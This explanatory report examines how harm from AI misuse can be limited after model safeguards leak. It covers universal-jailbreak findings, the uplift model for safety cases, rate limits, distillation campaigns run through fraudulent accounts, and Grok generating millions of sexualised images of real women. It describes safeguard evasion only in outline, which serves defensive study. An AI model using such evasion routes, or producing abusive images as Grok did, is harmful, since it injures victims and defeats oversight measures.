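# Limiting harm from AI misuse when the model's own safeguards fail

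## What can still prevent harm after a model gives a dangerous answer?

Companies that offer AI models to the public try to stop the models from helping people do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon, breaking into a hospital's computers or faking a politician's voice. Most of that effort goes into *model-level safety*, which consists of training a model to refuse harmful requests and using filters to check what users type and what the model writes back. Sometimes a user still gets a harmful output, called a *leak*.

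A leak is not yet a harm. Someone who holds dangerous instructions still has to understand them, gather materials and carry them out, and other people get chances to interfere along the way. A *downstream layer* is any measure that can still prevent or reduce harm when model-level safety has leaked. Five matter most:

- limits on who may use a model and how much
- detection and banning of accounts
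- watermarks, which are statistical or hidden signals in generated content that software can later recognise
- screening of orders for synthetic DNA
- incident response, the work of containing harm once somebody has noticed it

The line between model-level safety and the layers behind it is not entirely clear. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, groups filters with user monitoring because both rely on automated detection. But a filter checks one exchange as it happens, while user monitoring can draw on weeks of exchanges and can still trigger action after the model has answered.

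### Why model-level safety leaks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, looks for *universal jailbreaks*, which are single attacks that work across a wide range of forbidden requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and covering two years of this work, reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

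Breaking a leading model's safeguards now takes more effort. AISI tested two leading models, released six months apart, on biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier model's safeguards and more than 7 hours to break the later one's. The Decoder reported that in spring 2026 AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking how effective the final version was.

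These are hours of specialist work, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. The safeguards therefore probably turn away many casual misusers, but they are much less of an obstacle to a skilled person who can spend a weekend on the task. Developers plan with this in mind. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes using over 700,000 hours of AI-chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It also describes a standing process for reproducing, fixing and retesting jailbreaks that people report after release.

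Protection also varies widely between models. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI ran the same tests on four leading models and estimated the cost to an attacker of getting reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found no universal jailbreak below about $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but the other two models could be jailbroken for under $300 each. Since attackers can choose which model to use, the lower figures are a better guide to the risk than the higher ones, at least when the less protected models are capable enough for the attack.

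Greater ability alone won't make models resistant to attack. When AISI plotted models' general ability against their resistance, ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation (R² = 0.097). Safeguard strength seemed to depend mostly on how much effort the developer had put in. Coverage was uneven even within a single subject, and some models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

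*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, similarly concludes that developers still cannot fully prevent their models from doing even well-known and overtly harmful things. The second key update to the previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), reports that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. However, the 2026 report's trend data for ten attempts concern prompt injection, in which text from a third party hijacks a model that someone else is using. These data are a loose guide to what happens when the user wants to do harm.

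Outsiders may also find it harder to keep this evidence up to date. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports in September that AISI would not get access to test the two companies' new models. It was Anthropic's second such refusal within a month.

### Misses and false alarms

Any detector has a *miss rate*, the share of harmful cases it fails to stop or flag, and a *false alarm rate*, the share of legitimate cases it wrongly stops or flags. Making a filter stricter tends to lower the first but raise the second.

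OpenAI reports that on its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, which gives miss rates of 8.5% and 41%. These figures cover only the models' refusals, not the other safeguards around them, and would be different for a different set of attacks.

Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. A filter with a miss rate of 10% catches 90 of them. If its false alarm rate is 1%, it also stops 9,999 of the 999,900 legitimate conversations. More than 99% of the conversations it stops are therefore legitimate, even though both error rates seem reasonable. The developer can catch some of the 10 missed conversations by acting on weaker suspicion, but the filter will then stop more legitimate ones.

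This helps to explain why biology has better protection than most subjects. AISI suggests that a category of misuse is easier to defend against when it has few benign applications, because a strict filter then blocks little legitimate use. Computer security is harder because people who defend networks ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. Downstream layers face the same trade-off, since their false alarms can ban legitimate customers and delay laboratory orders.

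### The path of one harmful request

Suppose that a user opens an account with an AI company and asks for help in obtaining a dangerous virus.

The first limits apply to the user's account. The company may cap the number of requests, charge for access, or require *customer verification*, a check on who the user is and whether their purpose is legitimate. OpenAI, for instance, can reserve its models' most sensitive cybersecurity and biological capabilities for trusted defenders. These limits operate before anything has leaked, but they still count as a downstream layer because a project like this one takes many answers, and they restrict how many leaked answers the user can collect.

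The request then meets the filters and the model's own training. Say that both fail, and the user has an answer.

The company still has a record of the exchange, which it can use to detect misuse. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes one developer's approach in some detail. Automated classifiers monitor conversations in real time and can steer or stop a reply. The company also looks for patterns of violations on an account, which can lead to a warning or a ban. A ban cannot undo an answer already given, but it can keep the user from getting more. For some kinds of use, the company also summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries together, because certain kinds of abuse look harmful only in aggregate. Judging a request alongside earlier ones, from one account or many, is called *stateful monitoring*.

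Watermarking doesn't help in this case. The answer may well carry a hidden signal, but it sits in someone's private notes, where no one will run a detector on it. If the user had asked for a fake recording of a politician, the signal could have helped a platform label the clip as it spread. But Bengio and colleagues warn that people can forge or remove watermarks.

Next the user needs physical material. If they order synthetic DNA, the supplier can check the buyer and compare the order with known *sequences of concern*, which are stretches of DNA or RNA that help make a pathogen or toxin dangerous. Unusually, this screening works the same way whether the instructions came from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague.

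If all of that fails and people start to fall ill, only incident response is left. The developer can close the account and repair the weakness, but most of the response falls to people who may never have heard of the model. Health agencies trace contacts, impose quarantines and release stockpiled medicines. After a cyberattack, network staff isolate infected machines and rebuild them from offline backups.

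Four of the five layers apply to the virus request, because nobody would check for a watermark. Four also apply to the fake recording, because it involves no DNA. Only three apply to an attack on a computer network.

### When the misuser runs the model at home

All of this assumes that the model runs on the developer's servers. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download and run. Researchers can study such models, small organisations can adapt them cheaply, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. But a person who runs one privately has no account with the developer, so the developer cannot count their requests or ban them.

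| Layer | Where it acts | Who runs it | If the misuser runs an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | At the account, before and between requests | AI developer | Gone |
| Detection and banning | On the record of requests | AI developer | Gone |
| Watermarking | In the output, once someone checks it | AI developer adds the signal; platforms and others look for it | Usually gone |
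| DNA order screening | At the purchase of material | DNA suppliers | Remains |
| Incident response | After someone notices misuse or damage | AI developer, health agencies, network defenders, platforms | Remains outside the developer |

Watermarking usually disappears because the misuser now controls the software that produces the output. Researchers have tried putting identifying patterns into the model's weights, but Bengio and colleagues say that making these patterns survive changes to the model is an open problem.

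Open weights also weaken the safeguards in the model itself. According to AISI, users can cheaply remove an open-weight model's trained refusals and switch off any filters that come with it, and the developer cannot patch a copy that it does not host. The developer also cannot recall the model. Hosting sites can take down their copies, which deters casual users but does not stop someone who has already saved a copy.

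The most promising safeguard for these models is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less harmful knowledge to unlock. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this filtering was ten times more effective against harmful retraining than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. In October 2026, AISI assessed the approach on open-weight protein models and found it effective and selective, but not necessarily durable once someone trains the model further.

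How much this matters depends on how good open-weight models are, and they are not far behind closed ones. In mid-2026 AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open-weight models have been catching up, at least on cyber tasks. In December 2025 AISI estimated from outside data that the gap in general ability was 4 to 8 months.

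Benchmark scores are an imperfect proxy for dangerous ability, so these figures are not a precise forecast. Still, they suggest that safeguards on the leading closed models mostly delay misuse, by months rather than years. AISI argues that delay is still worthwhile. It describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between when defenders see a capability coming and when malicious users can get it cheaply, which governments and others can use to strengthen their defences.

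Those defences would have to include the two layers that remain in the table, DNA screening and incident response. Bengio and colleagues count both among measures for "societal resilience". They regard incident response to cyberattacks as relatively mature, but find little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against harms that involve AI.

### Slices of Swiss cheese

The usual argument for having many imperfect layers of defence is that a threat that gets through one will probably be stopped by the next. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this by drawing each defence as a slice of Swiss cheese, with holes for its weaknesses, and lining the slices up one behind another. They compare this to infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing together cut the risk substantially although none of them works every time.

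In this picture, a layer's miss rate is the total area of its holes, regardless of where they are. Bengio and colleagues define the approach in terms of "independent" safeguards. The whole argument depends on that independence, because multiplying the layers' miss rates together gives the correct chance that they all fail only if a failure in one layer makes failure in the next no more likely.

This may not hold for AI misuse, because misusers, unlike germs, can look for the weak spots in a defence. Those who reach the downstream layers are also likely to be more skilled or persistent than the average misuser, since they have already got past the model's safeguards. In addition, a single developer typically runs the limits on use, the account detection and the watermark. Downloading an open-weight model avoids the first two and usually the third, which makes it a *common-cause failure*, one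 event that defeats several layers at once. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards together as well as singly, since safeguards that work in isolation can still have weaknesses in combination. DNA suppliers and health agencies are outside the developer's systems, so a failure in those systems need not disable them too.

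## How can a layer's effect on harm be measured?

A layer's miss rate does not measure how much harm the missed cases cause. The number of requests it blocks is even less informative, because a filter can block more requests by being stricter. Anthropic's filters have a "safety margin", a band of requests they block out of caution although many are benign. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so blocks could rise even if the number of people planning an attack stayed the same.

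Even a perfect count of harmful requests would be a misleading measure of a layer's effect on harm. The filter might block 200 requests from one determined person and then let the next one through to be answered. Someone else might give up at the first refusal but would never have carried out an attack anyway. Some people will take a blocked request to another company's model, where it may succeed.

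Known cases of misuse have a different problem, which is that they can't give a rate of harm. In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from fraud to biological misuse. But it chose the most notable of the cases it had noticed.

The harm a layer prevents is the difference between the harm that occurs with it and the harm that would occur without it. Researchers can't measure this difference by counting large attacks, which are too rare, so they have to model it.

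### The uplift model

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one such model. It starts from the observation that a large-scale attack takes a novice a long time and that many people will give up before finishing. An AI assistant shortens the work, so more people finish, but safeguards lengthen it again. The *evasion cost* is the time a misuser must spend getting past the safeguards, and the AI system's *uplift* is the extra expected harm from making it available.

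A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the person spends more than two weeks on it. The model then needs these quantities:

- *a*, the expected number of attempts in a year
- *D*, the expected damage from one successful attempt, for example in deaths or dollars
- *f(t)*, the distribution of how long people are willing to keep trying
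- *p(t)*, the chance that an attempt succeeds if the person spends time *t* on it
- *E(r)*, the total time it takes to get past the safeguards for *r* requests

The success curve *p(t)* comes in three versions: one for a world without the AI assistant (p_none), one for an assistant with no safeguards (p_pre) and one for an assistant with safeguards (p_post). Without the assistant, the annual risk is:

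R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

The integral runs over every length of time from zero upwards. It averages the chance of success over people with different amounts of patience. Multiplying by *a* gives the expected number of successful attacks, and multiplying by *D* turns that into expected damage. (The paper prints p_pre in this equation, but its own definitions require p_none.) The risk with a safeguarded assistant has the same form, and uplift is the difference between the two:

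R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

U = R_post − R_none

Experts estimate p_none directly, and they estimate p_pre with the help of tests of what the AI can do. Clymer and colleagues then obtain p_post by stretching p_pre:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

*Q* is the number of harmful requests a novice makes per unit of time without safeguards, so making *r* requests takes r/Q. With safeguards, the same novice needs extra time E(r) to reach the same point and have the same chance of success.

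### A worked example

Suppose 100 people a year attempt an attack, and anyone who persists long enough has a 5% chance of success. These figures are invented.

| | Time needed | Share who persist that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model without safeguards | 10 weeks | 20% | 100 × 20% × 5% = 1 |
| AI model with safeguards | 20 weeks | 5% | 100 × 5% × 5% = 0.25 |
| No AI | 30 weeks | 2% | 100 × 2% × 5% = 0.1 |

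The AI model's uplift is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 successful attacks a year without safeguards and 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15 with them. If each success did $1 billion of damage, the safeguards would cut the uplift from $900 million a year to $150 million.

Evading the safeguards adds 10 weeks to the misuser's project, the difference between the first row and the second. If the project takes 100 requests, that is about half a working day per request.

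The safeguards remove five-sixths of the uplift. The number of attempts and the damage per success cancel out of that fraction, which is useful because both are very hard to estimate. A developer that doesn't know how many people attempt such attacks could still learn something about how much its safeguards help, but not whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### How to measure evasion cost

To estimate E(r), specialists first write a set of harmful requests that represents the whole project, and keep it from the team that builds the safeguards. A *red team*, a group that the developer pays to attack its safeguards, then tries to get the model to answer the requests. The developer scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the unprotected model's. From these scores, the developer plots a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent for each tester, then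 combines the curves and extrapolates from them.

Bans need a separate test, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for weaknesses. In the main test, the developer leaves accounts open but tells testers each time it would have banned one, and adds a time penalty. A second red team tries to get past the identity checks to work out how long the penalty should be. Experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the testers can't use.

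AISI found that an expert needed more than 7 hours to break one model's biological safeguards. This measures how long evasion takes, but the figure can't be used directly in the uplift model because the 7 hours produced a universal jailbreak. If the jailbreak kept working, the misuser would spend that time only once for the whole project. The 10 weeks in the worked example would grow by about a day, and uplift would barely fall below 0.9.

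If the developer repaired the weakness every week, and finding a new one always took another working day, the misuser would lose one day in five and the project would take 12.5 weeks. A novice would presumably lose much more time than an expert. But a safeguard that is hard to break once may still add little delay unless repairs and bans force the misuser to keep spending time on it.

Measuring the effort needed to evade a layer could also overstate the danger. AISI cautions that a model's compliance with harmful requests may not indicate risk, since its answers may be inaccurate or too difficult for a novice to use.

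### Where the five layers enter

Clymer and colleagues count account bans and identity checks as part of the difficulty of evading safeguards. Measures that make society more resilient reduce the chance that an attempt to cause harm succeeds, or the damage if it does, whether or not the person has AI help. Each of the five layers can be classified by which of these effects it has.

| Layer | Term it mainly changes | How |
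|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | E(r) rises | Quotas and identity checks add time |
| Detection and banning | E(r) rises | The misuser has to regain access or work more cautiously |
| Watermarking | D falls | Platforms can recognise and label a fake sooner |
| DNA order screening | p(t) falls, with or without AI | A supplier refuses material the project needs |
| Incident response | D falls; E(r) rises if the developer repairs a weakness | Responders contain the damage |

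Some effects don't fit the uplift model well. The model counts only time, but a subscription fee costs money. If a developer's report to the police led to an arrest, the attempt would end altogether. Fear of arrest might also reduce the number of attempts, which the model treats as fixed.

Uplift is also too narrow a measure for the layers outside the developer's control. If DNA screening stopped half of all attacks that would otherwise succeed, expected successes in the worked example would fall from 0.25 to 0.125 with a safeguarded AI model, and from 0.1 to 0.05 without AI. Uplift would fall by 0.075, but expected successes with the model would fall by 0.125. The difference of 0.05 is attacks that would have succeeded even if nobody had built the AI model, and preventing those is worth just as much. For DNA screening and incident response, the better measure is the fall in total risk, R_post.

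The choice of baseline also matters. If anyone could download an equally capable model without safeguards, misusers could ignore the protected one, and one success a year would be expected whether or not the protected model existed. Compared with a baseline that includes the unprotected model, the protected model's uplift would be zero, but its safeguards would also prevent no harm.

For this reason, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) considers two kinds of risk. Marginal risk is the risk Anthropic's models add to that from other developers' systems. Absolute risk is the risk the world would face if all developers had similar models and practices. A developer could have a low marginal risk only because its competitors are careless, so absolute risk is a fairer test of its safeguards.

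### Safety cases and the correction period

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the uplift model as the part missing from such an argument, because it connects the results of safeguard tests to decisions about releasing an AI model.

The example safety case's main claim is that the AI assistant does not raise expected harm above a threshold, *T*. To support it, the developer first argues that the assistant could cross the threshold only by helping novices along one particular route to harm. The developer then has to show that its tests don't overstate how well the safeguards work. Among other things, this requires testers who are more skilled than a typical novice and have a real incentive to succeed. Finally, the developer argues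 that the safeguards will stay in place as long as the assistant is available.

Once a model is released, many more people look for weaknesses and may share what they find, so an estimate made before release goes out of date. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the developer to keep testing after release and to act before the estimated risk crosses *T*. They give the developer a *correction period* of one month, a length they call arbitrary, to improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the model.

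They simulated a deployment many times to check whether a month is short enough. Novices began attempts at random moments, and at a chosen point a universal jailbreak made the safeguards useless. Risk rose quickly and then levelled off at a higher rate. With their example inputs, the risk crossed the threshold three months after the jailbreak, so a developer that reacted within a month would have had time to spare.

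The delay occurs because attempts take weeks to complete. In the worked example, someone who starts on the day of the collapse still needs 10 weeks. Someone already 10 weeks into a 20-week project needs only 5 more, because the work done so far would have taken 5 weeks with an unprotected model, assuming that evasion takes up time evenly. A few people close to finishing benefit almost immediately. The three-month figure therefore depends on the inputs, and a threshold closer to the starting risk would leave less time.

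The simulation also holds the number of attempts fixed after the collapse. This seems optimistic if news of the jailbreak spreads, since an easier project may attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

A larger worry is that the risk starts to rise when safeguards fail, not when the developer finds out. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, according to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the filters against biological misuse did not run on contractors' traffic for eleven months. Contractors are presumably much less dangerous than the general public, so this was not the total collapse in the simulation. But an eleven-month failure would far outlast a three-month margin, however quickly the developer acted once it knew.

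### How well do the assumptions hold?

Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false, but they think developers can make all of them conservative, meaning that any error overstates the risk.

The average number of successes can be calculated without assuming that attempts are independent, because expected successes add up even when attempts are linked. If safeguards held for nine years in ten and failed completely in the tenth, the worked example would give an average of 0.325 successes a year (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1), even though successes would be concentrated in the bad year. But other terms may change when attacks come together. Health agencies dealing with two outbreaks at once may contain each of them less well, which raises *D*, and one success may inspire imitators, which raises *a*. An average can also hide the risk of a very bad year.

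The uplift model also assumes that causing harm takes a long time. Anthropic makes a similar assumption about biological weapons: it expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. On that view, a jailbreak that works for a day is not much use. Anthropic had predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on one day in every 5 to 10, or less often, and in February it said that it knew of none in more than six months. But it also admits that it can't be confident that a non-expert would need help over such a long period. A misuser might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help, so a jailbreak that works for a single day could be enough.

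The assumption is wrong for many other harms. A fake recording can spread within hours, so a month's correction period would be useless against it. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast harms as an open problem.

Researchers can also measure AI assistance with these harms by scoring how much usable help models give, as AISI did for different scenarios in a study of fraud. It found that current text-based models offered limited practical help, while "uncensored" open-weight models offered noticeably more. These scores are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure how many victims there would be or how much money they would lose.

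The weakest part of the uplift model is probably its inputs, many of which are expert guesses. The share of people who will persist is especially important, and it is a guess about a small and secretive group. If 10% of misusers in the worked example, rather than 5%, were willing to spend 20 weeks, expected successes with safeguards would be 0.5 and uplift would be 0.4, more than twice the original estimate. By contrast, attempts and damage scale every row of the example equally.

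So far, experiments can replace only a little of the guesswork. Anthropic gave participants two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic also calls this ratio "uplift", but it compares scores for written plans, not expected harm. Every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic says it is hard to predict from such results whether someone would succeed in a real project lasting months, partly because experts disagree about how much hands-on skill matters.

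Small trials can also miss real dangers. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that studies of harmful uplift should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and that too many existing studies are too small. It also recommends that researchers show that any effect lies below a limit they set in advance, rather than treat the lack of a significant difference as proof of safety.

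Clymer and colleagues describe their work as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They think it is still generally better than no model, and this seems right as long as people use it to see which inputs matter and don't treat its output as a forecast. If a developer handles this uncertainty by choosing the most pessimistic value for every input, it will keep raising false alarms, impose needless restrictions, and may stop taking its own estimates seriously.

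### Have developers published such estimates?

In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* reported that some developers and outside researchers had begun to explore how to turn safeguard tests into estimates of the remaining risk. Anthropic's risk reports are the nearest published equivalent from a developer, but they rate risk in words. In February 2026, Anthropic rated its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", without giving an expected number of attacks or deaths. OpenAI or Google may have gone further.

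Verbal ratings make it hard to track change. According to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), Anthropic said in August that the risks of the most serious harms were still low, but not as low as in its previous report. That could mean a rise of 10% or a tenfold rise. Similarly, in its assessment of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic described breaking their cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", but the uplift model needs an estimate in hours.

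Outside researchers have tried to supply numbers. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success, much as the uplift model does. Unlike Clymer and colleagues, they allow for AI increasing the number of attacks. They then multiply the result by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model: 1 for ordinary public access, less than 1 for restricted access, and potentially more than 1 for open weights.

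For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their attack volumes, success rates and release multipliers are illustrative assumptions. For biological attacks, they judge the evidence too thin to support any figure. They also say that their evidence is weakest on how much the release conditions change the harm, which a developer would need to know to judge its limits on use.

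## How much do rate limits and paywalls slow misuse?

AI companies cap each customer's usage mainly for commercial reasons, but the caps can also slow misuse. A *rate limit* caps the number of requests an account can make per minute, hour or day. Because some requests are much longer than others, companies also cap *tokens*, the word fragments that models read and write. A spending limit stops an account when its bill reaches a set amount. New accounts often start with low limits, which rise as the customer builds a payment history. A *paywall* gives non-paying users no access.

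Rate limits can reduce harm by capping how much harmful material one account produces. They can also make repeated attempts to get past the model's safeguards slow or expensive. If one jailbreak attempt in 1,000 succeeds, an account with 50 requests a day would need 20 days on average, while software with no cap could make 1,000 attempts very quickly. But someone with 20 accounts would need only one day, so both effects depend on how hard it is to get more accounts.

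### Which harms need volume?

Fraud usually depends on volume. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio in China that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps. Over two weeks in April, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for these personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people. The harm from a scheme like this grows with the number of people it reaches, so a limit that halved the messages would probably prevent a good part of it. The same is true of spam and mass image abuse. But each persona sent only about 36 messages a day on average, so if the studio had given each one its own account, only a very low daily cap would have slowed the scheme.

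Other harms need only a few good answers. In the uplift model's worked example, the project took 100 requests over 10 weeks without safeguards, or 10 a week. A cap of 10 a day would never affect it, and a cap of one a day would make the model useless to almost everyone else. A capable user can also get a lot done in a short session. In one of Anthropic's cases, a scientist used Claude to draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Anthropic does not claim that the scientist intended harm.

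Some biological projects use more than that. Another researcher, who worked on bird flu, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. That might be about a hundred a day, which a busy professional could also reach in ordinary work.

### Model copying as a test of volume limits

The best-measured test comes from companies that copied Claude through *distillation*, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models. Distillation takes a very large number of answers, so a volume limit should have a better chance of working against it than against almost any other misuse.

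Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In September, Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven Chinese developers. The largest, by Alibaba, involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the copiers generally went through resellers, who open accounts in bulk under false identities and often pay with stolen cards. For several campaigns, Anthropic's September figures allow an estimate of how hard the copiers worked each account:

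| Campaign (2026) | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 | about 860 |
| Zhipu, June | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, one ten-day period | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | under 6 |

Moonshot was passing its own customers' requests to Claude and saving at least some of the answers for training. On average, each of its accounts used Claude less than many people use a chatbot at work. If Anthropic had capped every account at 100 exchanges a day, it would hardly have affected Moonshot or Xiaomi, unless their traffic was very uneven.

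The same cap would have cut Alibaba's peak from 3 million exchanges a day to 350,000, but only if Alibaba kept the same number of accounts. With 30,000 accounts, it could have returned to 3 million. For comparison, one reseller network that Anthropic had described in February ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

A little arithmetic shows why cheap accounts are such a problem. If an account costs *k* dollars, allows *c* requests a day and survives for *d* days, the cap adds a cost per request of:

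k / (c × d)

An account that costs $10, allows 100 requests a day and lasts 30 days (invented figures) adds a third of a cent to the cost of each request. To raise that to more than 3 cents, the company could cut the cap to 10 requests a day, find and close bad accounts within 3 days, or make accounts ten times as expensive to obtain. Cutting the cap is the easiest option to carry out, but it immediately affects legitimate customers. A spending limit is also weaker when the card is stolen, because it only restricts how much the misuser takes from each victim.

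It is hard to tell from these campaigns how much limits slow copying, because Anthropic did not report what limits the accounts had, and nobody knows how much the copiers would have taken without any. Anthropic could also count only the campaigns it found, and it has a commercial interest in how people see its competitors. Still, whatever limits there were allowed 3 million exchanges in a day. Reducing the volume might not have helped much, since Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

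Other restrictions seem to have made more difference. Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cyber abilities of Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, because of the safeguards on its answers. Zhipu moved to an older Claude model and to a competitor's model, which it judged to have weaker safeguards. Anthropic also saw no attempts to copy its Mythos models, which it doesn't offer to the general public. So limiting who can use a model may work better than limiting how much each account can use it, although Anthropic could have missed attempts to copy Mythos.

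Per-account limits still help indirectly because they force a large operation to spread over many accounts, and coordination between those accounts leaves traces. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent traffic in sync, a pattern that detection across accounts can pick up.

### What happened when Grok's image tool went behind a paywall?

Copying campaigns involve organised companies with money to spend. Much image abuse is casual, and here a paywall might be expected to do better.

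The clearest case began in late December 2025 on X, the social network owned by Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Users could ask the public account of Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter other people's photos, and many asked it to undress women and sometimes children. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted 311,762 images from Grok in the nine days before its output surged and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the later images sexualised women.

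X's free image tools had daily limits from the start, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). A daily limit restrains a few people who each make thousands of images, but it does little when a great many people make a few each. The number of images can then rise 14-fold without anyone exceeding the limit.

On January 8 or 9 (reports differ), X began allowing only paying users to request images from Grok's account. Conger and colleagues say this significantly reduced the number of images, but they don't give a count for the days afterwards. AI Forensics, a European non-profit that had collected Grok's images, reports in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) that verified (paying) users made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them after it. If those users kept making images at the same rate and nobody subscribed to regain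 access, the total would have fallen by about 78%. In WIRED's *X Didn’t Fix Grok's ‘Undressing’ Problem*, Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics says the prompts and results were of the same kind, "just fewer than before".

A fall of 78% would be large, but the paywall was a crude filter. If verified users made the same share of the abusive images as of the harmless ones, it blocked 78% of both and let through the other 22%.

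AI Forensics reports that about half of Grok's images showed people in minimal clothing before the change, and less than 10% did by January 13 or 14. A paywall that reduced all kinds of images equally would not change this share, so AI Forensics suspects that X had introduced other safeguards. A filter that blocked only images of people in minimal clothing would have to catch about nine in ten of them to reduce the share from half to a tenth. Such a filter would let through a smaller share of these images than the paywall did, and would restrict other users far less. Users may also have changed what they asked for as the outrage grew.

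On January 14, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit images to put real people in revealing clothing. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that the restriction applied to subscribers too. Any count from after that date therefore mixes the effects of the paywall and the content rule.

### Did the abuse stop or move?

Some of the misuse could easily have moved to routes the paywall didn't cover. Gold reported for CNN, in *After ‘Digital Undressing’ Criticism, Elon Musk’s Grok Limits Some Image Generation*, that the paywall covered only one of the ways to use Grok on X. An "edit image" button still worked without a subscription, and so did Grok's app and website. The website did not ask users to log in, according to *Grok’d*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience. Images made there would not appear in counts of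 what Grok posted on X. They may do less damage on average, because Grok's account posted its images publicly, often in reply to the victim's own photo. But AI Forensics found that the material people made outside X was much more explicit.

Research on an earlier shutdown also suggests displacement. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) looks at 4chan, an anonymous message board, after a large deepfake site closed and the US House of Representatives passed a law against such images in spring 2025. The researchers compared posting in 4chan's section for adult image requests with a *synthetic control*, which uses data from other forums to estimate what would have happened without these events. The section received on average about 3,294 more posts than the control, and 86.1% of sampled posts were requests for fake explicit images of real people.

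This evidence is suggestive at best, because the p-value was 0.1 and 4chan had been offline for eleven days shortly before. A paywall is also milder than closing a site, so fewer people might leave.

The best argument for the paywall is that subscribers have to give billing details, which CIR points out makes abusers easier to trace and makes it harder for them to come back under another name. Payment by cryptocurrency weakens this, but CIR thinks that even then the barrier is far higher for casual abusers. Its data offer some support for treating many abusers as casual. Only 6 of the 20 most prolific users it identified had joined X in 2025, so most had not opened a new account for the purpose.

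However, traceability helps only if somebody acts on it. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, reported that critics called the restriction "insulting" and "not effective", and the verified users who had made a fifth of the images could keep making them after the restriction began.

Better evidence may come from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, records that Ofcom announced an audit of Grok on X for February and March 2026, using accounts Ofcom controlled. But the audit came after both changes, so it can't separate their effects. Ofcom's investigation was still open in October, and Ofcom had decided that it didn't extend to xAI itself.

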